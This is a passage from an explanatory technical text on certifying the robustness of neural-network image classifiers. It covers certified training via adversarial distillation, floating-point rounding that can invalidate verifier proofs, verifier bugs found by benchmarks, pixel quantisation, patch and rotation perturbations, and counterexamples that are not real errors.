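| Original image | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Worst allowed image | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.10 |
| Interval bounds on the folded margins | −0.1 | −0.3 | 1.24 |
| Separate interval for each logit | −0.7 | −0.9 | 1.70 |

Adversarial training uses the loss on an image found by an attack, which can't exceed 1.10 here. The resulting networks often withstand attacks well, but this is hard to prove with a verifier. Training only on interval bounds gives networks that are easy to verify but less accurate on ordinary images. Tighter linear bounds have given worse results in training than loose intervals. One explanation is that they make the loss less smooth and harder to reduce.

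The best recent methods combine an attack with interval bounds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, start with a teacher network that has already undergone adversarial training. They then train a second network, the student, with the loss

(1 − α) × (difference from the teacher) + α × (interval-bound loss)

The first part compares the student's probabilities on an attacked image with the teacher's on the original. The second part uses the vector of worst-case margins. The weight α can be very small. In tests on TinyImageNet with values from 0.0005 to 0.05, reducing α improved ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once α was too small.

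Certified accuracy measures the same thing as verified accuracy in the earlier tests, and the verifier here is α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, the new method reached 65.08%, compared with 64.60% for the best earlier method and 55.99% for training on interval bounds alone. At 8/255 it reached 35.84%, the best result in the comparison for ReLU networks, but a network with a specialised architecture reached 40.39%.

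Melis and colleagues also report an advantage of up to 5.4 percentage points over CC-DIST, another method that uses a teacher. They compared against their own rerun of CC-DIST, which certified 59.80% of CIFAR-10 images. The published CC-DIST result is 64.60%, so most of the gap may come from the choice of teacher and settings.

Comparing the teacher with the student shows more clearly what the margins in the loss achieve. At 2/255, the teacher classified 88.67% of ordinary images correctly and kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student's accuracy was lower, at 79.21% on ordinary images and 68.39% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could prove all nine pairwise properties for 65.08% of the test images. Only about 3% of the images withstood AutoAttack but could not be certified.

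## Whether a proof covers the classifier in use

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function and a set of images. The classifier in use is a computer program, and its rounding errors can make the statement false for the program even though it is true for the function. An attacker may also use images from outside the set.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, with exact sums and products. The program that classifies images uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so it rounds after each operation. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps about seven decimal digits.

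Rounding means that the order of additions can change the result. In float32, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. Software libraries add numbers in whichever order is fastest on the hardware, so the same network can produce slightly different logits on a CPU and a GPU.

To see how this can undo a proof, suppose the example network runs on a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits and rounds exact halves to the even digit. At an L-infinity budget of 0.249, the smallest exact margin between A and B is 0.002, so the pairwise property is true. The image (0.824, 0.151) reaches this minimum, with h1 = 0.673 and h2 = 0.175:

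| Calculation of A's logit | A's logit | B's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.348 | 1.346 | 0.002 |
| Rounded, (h1 + h2) + 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Rounded, (h1 + 0.5) + h2 | 1.34 | 1.35 | −0.01 |

The folded margin, h2 − h1 + 0.5, is 0.002 even on this machine. The classifier compares the two rounded logits instead, so checking the folded network would miss the problem.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced such failures on trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They constructed images that MIPVerify could only just prove robust, then found altered versions within the perturbation budget that the running program classified differently. Rounding errors differed between implementations of the same layer, so they searched separately for each implementation.

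These images were chosen to be borderline, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also looked for failures on ordinary test images. The certifier under test compares the clean margin with a Lipschitz bound and does its own arithmetic exactly. On three float32 networks, Murray found false certificates only at L2 budgets between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the networks' standard budgets, from 0.141 to 0.3, Murray attacked the certified test images and found no false certificates.

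### What a safety offset can repair

A user can allow for rounding error by requiring the margin to exceed an offset m instead of zero. This works if m is at least as large as the greatest difference between the exact and computed margins for any input in the set.

On the three-digit machine, four operations can round: the sum x1 + x2, the two additions in A's logit, and the doubling of h1 in B's logit. For images whose pixels have three decimals, each operation adds an error of at most 0.005 at the budgets considered here, so the total error in the margin is at most 0.02. The smallest exact margin is 0.5 − 2ε, so an offset of 0.02 gives a valid proof for the program at every budget below 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the mathematical function.

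A guessed offset gives no such guarantee, because the size of the rounding error depends on the weights. Murray showed this by adding a large constant to the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelling it in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a budget of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the budget that the program classified differently. The same change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

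Murray's own certifier first rules out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format. It then bounds the rounding error over the whole L2 ball and adds that bound to the required margin. Most of the networks tested lose few certificates as a result. The CIFAR-10 network loses more, but using measurements from a higher-precision run recovers most of them.

A proved rounding bound still depends on assumptions about the program. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that classify normally in some computing environments and get almost everything wrong in others, depending on the precision or the order of additions. No verifier they tested detected all of these networks. Running a verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse the network's mathematical function instead of the program that computes it. Szász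 and colleagues expect a workable solution to require strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations.

The term "floating-point soundness" can therefore be ambiguous. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers say their tool has this property, but the claim may mean only that the verifier's own rounding can't invalidate its bounds on the mathematical function.

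Szász's networks and Murray's modified ones were built deliberately, so they matter most to someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. For an ordinary network, rounding is mainly a concern when the proved margin is tiny.

### Stating the arithmetic in the query

VNN-LIB 1.0 gave users no way to specify which arithmetic they meant. In version 2.0, they specify it through the type they declare for the pixels and logits. According to Roy and colleagues, a user who declares them as `real`, as in the earlier listing, also acknowledges that the answer may be wrong for the running program. A user who declares them as `float32` is asking about the model as it runs. A query that uses `real` must use it throughout.

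The `float32` declaration makes the question clearer, but it doesn't specify every detail of the calculation. The ONNX format has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but it had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues wrote. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, also point out that ONNX files omit implementation details that such a proof needs.

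The yearly verification competition has had the same difficulty. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance earlier editions allowed for counterexamples changes the problem, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, the altered image had to satisfy the budget exactly, and the organisers computed its logits with one fixed version of the software. If those logits missed the output condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still earned points, but its answer could not invalidate another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that the verdict on very close cases still depends on the software.

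Another approach is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs, which can analyze floating-point operations directly. Their 912 tasks range from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of tasks, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. Rounding can complicate even a single function. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

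### Testing verifiers for false proofs

A verifier can also be wrong because of an ordinary bug. At the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query on a set of vision transformers. No other tool had a counterexample, and the organisers only later found that the proofs were unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, the benchmark of false properties mentioned earlier, to catch such errors. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else, producing 26 networks and 206 false properties. Each network has two classes, so every property compares the true label with a single target.

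α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs of 10 of these false properties when they split on hidden units, and the 2023 version of Marabou reported 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none. The errors in the first two tools came from a library they shared, which handled some average-pooling layers incorrectly, and its developers have since fixed it. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they use the same code. A safety offset is no remedy for a bug of this kind, because nothing limits how wrong the resulting bound can be.

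### Images stored with 256 levels

Most image files store each pixel value as a whole number k from 0 to 255, which becomes k/255 on the scale from 0 to 1. A verifier usually also lets pixels take any value between these levels. A proof therefore covers every stored image in the input set, and many images that no 8-bit file can contain. A counterexample may be one that no such file can contain, and rounding its pixels to the nearest levels can remove the violation or move the image outside the budget.

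The original image in the running example, (0.6, 0.4), corresponds to the levels (153, 102). At a budget of 0.25, the counterexample (0.65, 0.15) corresponds to (165.75, 38.25), which an 8-bit file cannot store because its levels are whole numbers. Rounding to (166, 38) changes the second pixel by 64/255, or about 0.251, which exceeds the budget. Level 39 keeps the image within the budget, but the margin is then about 0.006, so the property holds. The verifier correctly reports a violation, but no stored image within this budget violates the property.

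Someone who cares only about stored images can avoid this case by rounding an L-infinity budget down to a whole number of levels. Here, a budget of 63/255 covers the same stored images as 0.25, and the property is true throughout the smaller box. False alarms are still possible, because a counterexample inside the box can lie between levels. A user should therefore round the counterexample, measure the change again and rerun the classifier. If the violation disappears, the property remains undecided for stored images, because another stored image may still violate it.

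Considering only stored images doesn't solve the rounding problem in the network either. All the false certificates Murray found at standard budgets involved pairs of 8-bit images.

### Changes outside the budget

A proof for one budget does not cover slightly larger changes, or many changes that a person would consider minor. Suppose a digit contains a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving the stroke sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 white. The digit looks the same, but the change has an L-infinity size of 1 and an L2 size of √40, or about 6.3. The largest L2 budget for MNIST in the tests described earlier was 1.0.

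Stickers and other patches usually fall outside the budget because, although they change few pixels, they may change each one completely. A verifier can still handle a patch by using a different input set. For a 5-by-5 patch at a known position, the 25 pixels under it range from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. This set is a box, and the inequality between the true and target logits stays the same. If the attacker can place the patch anywhere on a 28-by-28 image, the verifier has 576 positions to check.

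Rotation is harder to describe because it changes all the pixels together. The rotated versions of an image form a curve, and a box around this curve also contains many images that no rotation produces. Dividing the range of angles into small steps gives tighter boxes but requires more queries.

### Counterexamples that are not mistakes

The pairwise property assumes that every image in the input set still shows the true class. With a large enough budget, this assumption fails for some images. If two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, the image halfway between them belongs to both input sets, and no classifier can give it both labels. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the input sets of every pair of images overlap, because a uniformly grey image belongs to all of them.

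The assumption can also fail at small budgets if the original image is ambiguous. A badly written 0 may already look somewhat like a 6, and a slight change can make either label reasonable. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures how often verifiers report such images as errors. It uses an imagined expert, called an oracle, who gives each image one or more acceptable labels. A counterexample is a false positive if the network's label is among them, and a true positive otherwise.

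Experts can't label thousands of images by hand, so the researchers replaced the oracle with a vote among 9 classifiers for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. They accepted any label that about 30% of the classifiers chose. They then ran α,β-CROWN on three networks for each dataset, with budgets of 0.03 or 0.05, and checked the counterexamples for one network per dataset by eye:

| Counterexamples | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
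|---|---|---|
| Total | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the vote | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| False positives after the manual check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The vote was a poor substitute for manual checking, which on MNIST reversed 13 of the vote's 48 false positives and found 44 that the vote had missed. The paper reports a corrected MNIST false-positive rate of 12.86%, but its counts give 11.4%, which agrees with its true-positive rate of 88.63%. The paper also presents the vote's rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 2.0% for CIFAR-10 as rates for the whole datasets, but they match only these two networks. Over all three networks, the vote's rates are 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

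Most of the counterexamples were therefore real errors, at least at these small budgets. The researchers also changed the query so that the verifier searched only for labels the vote had not accepted for the original image. If A and C were both acceptable in the example network, the changed query would be the one for exact targeted success with target B, which no image satisfies.

On the same MNIST network, the new query reduced false positives from 79 to 22, but the number of images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307. For more than half of the 79 images whose first counterexample was defensible, the verifier found another counterexample that was a real error. A defensible counterexample is therefore not a reason to assume that the classifier is safe on that image.
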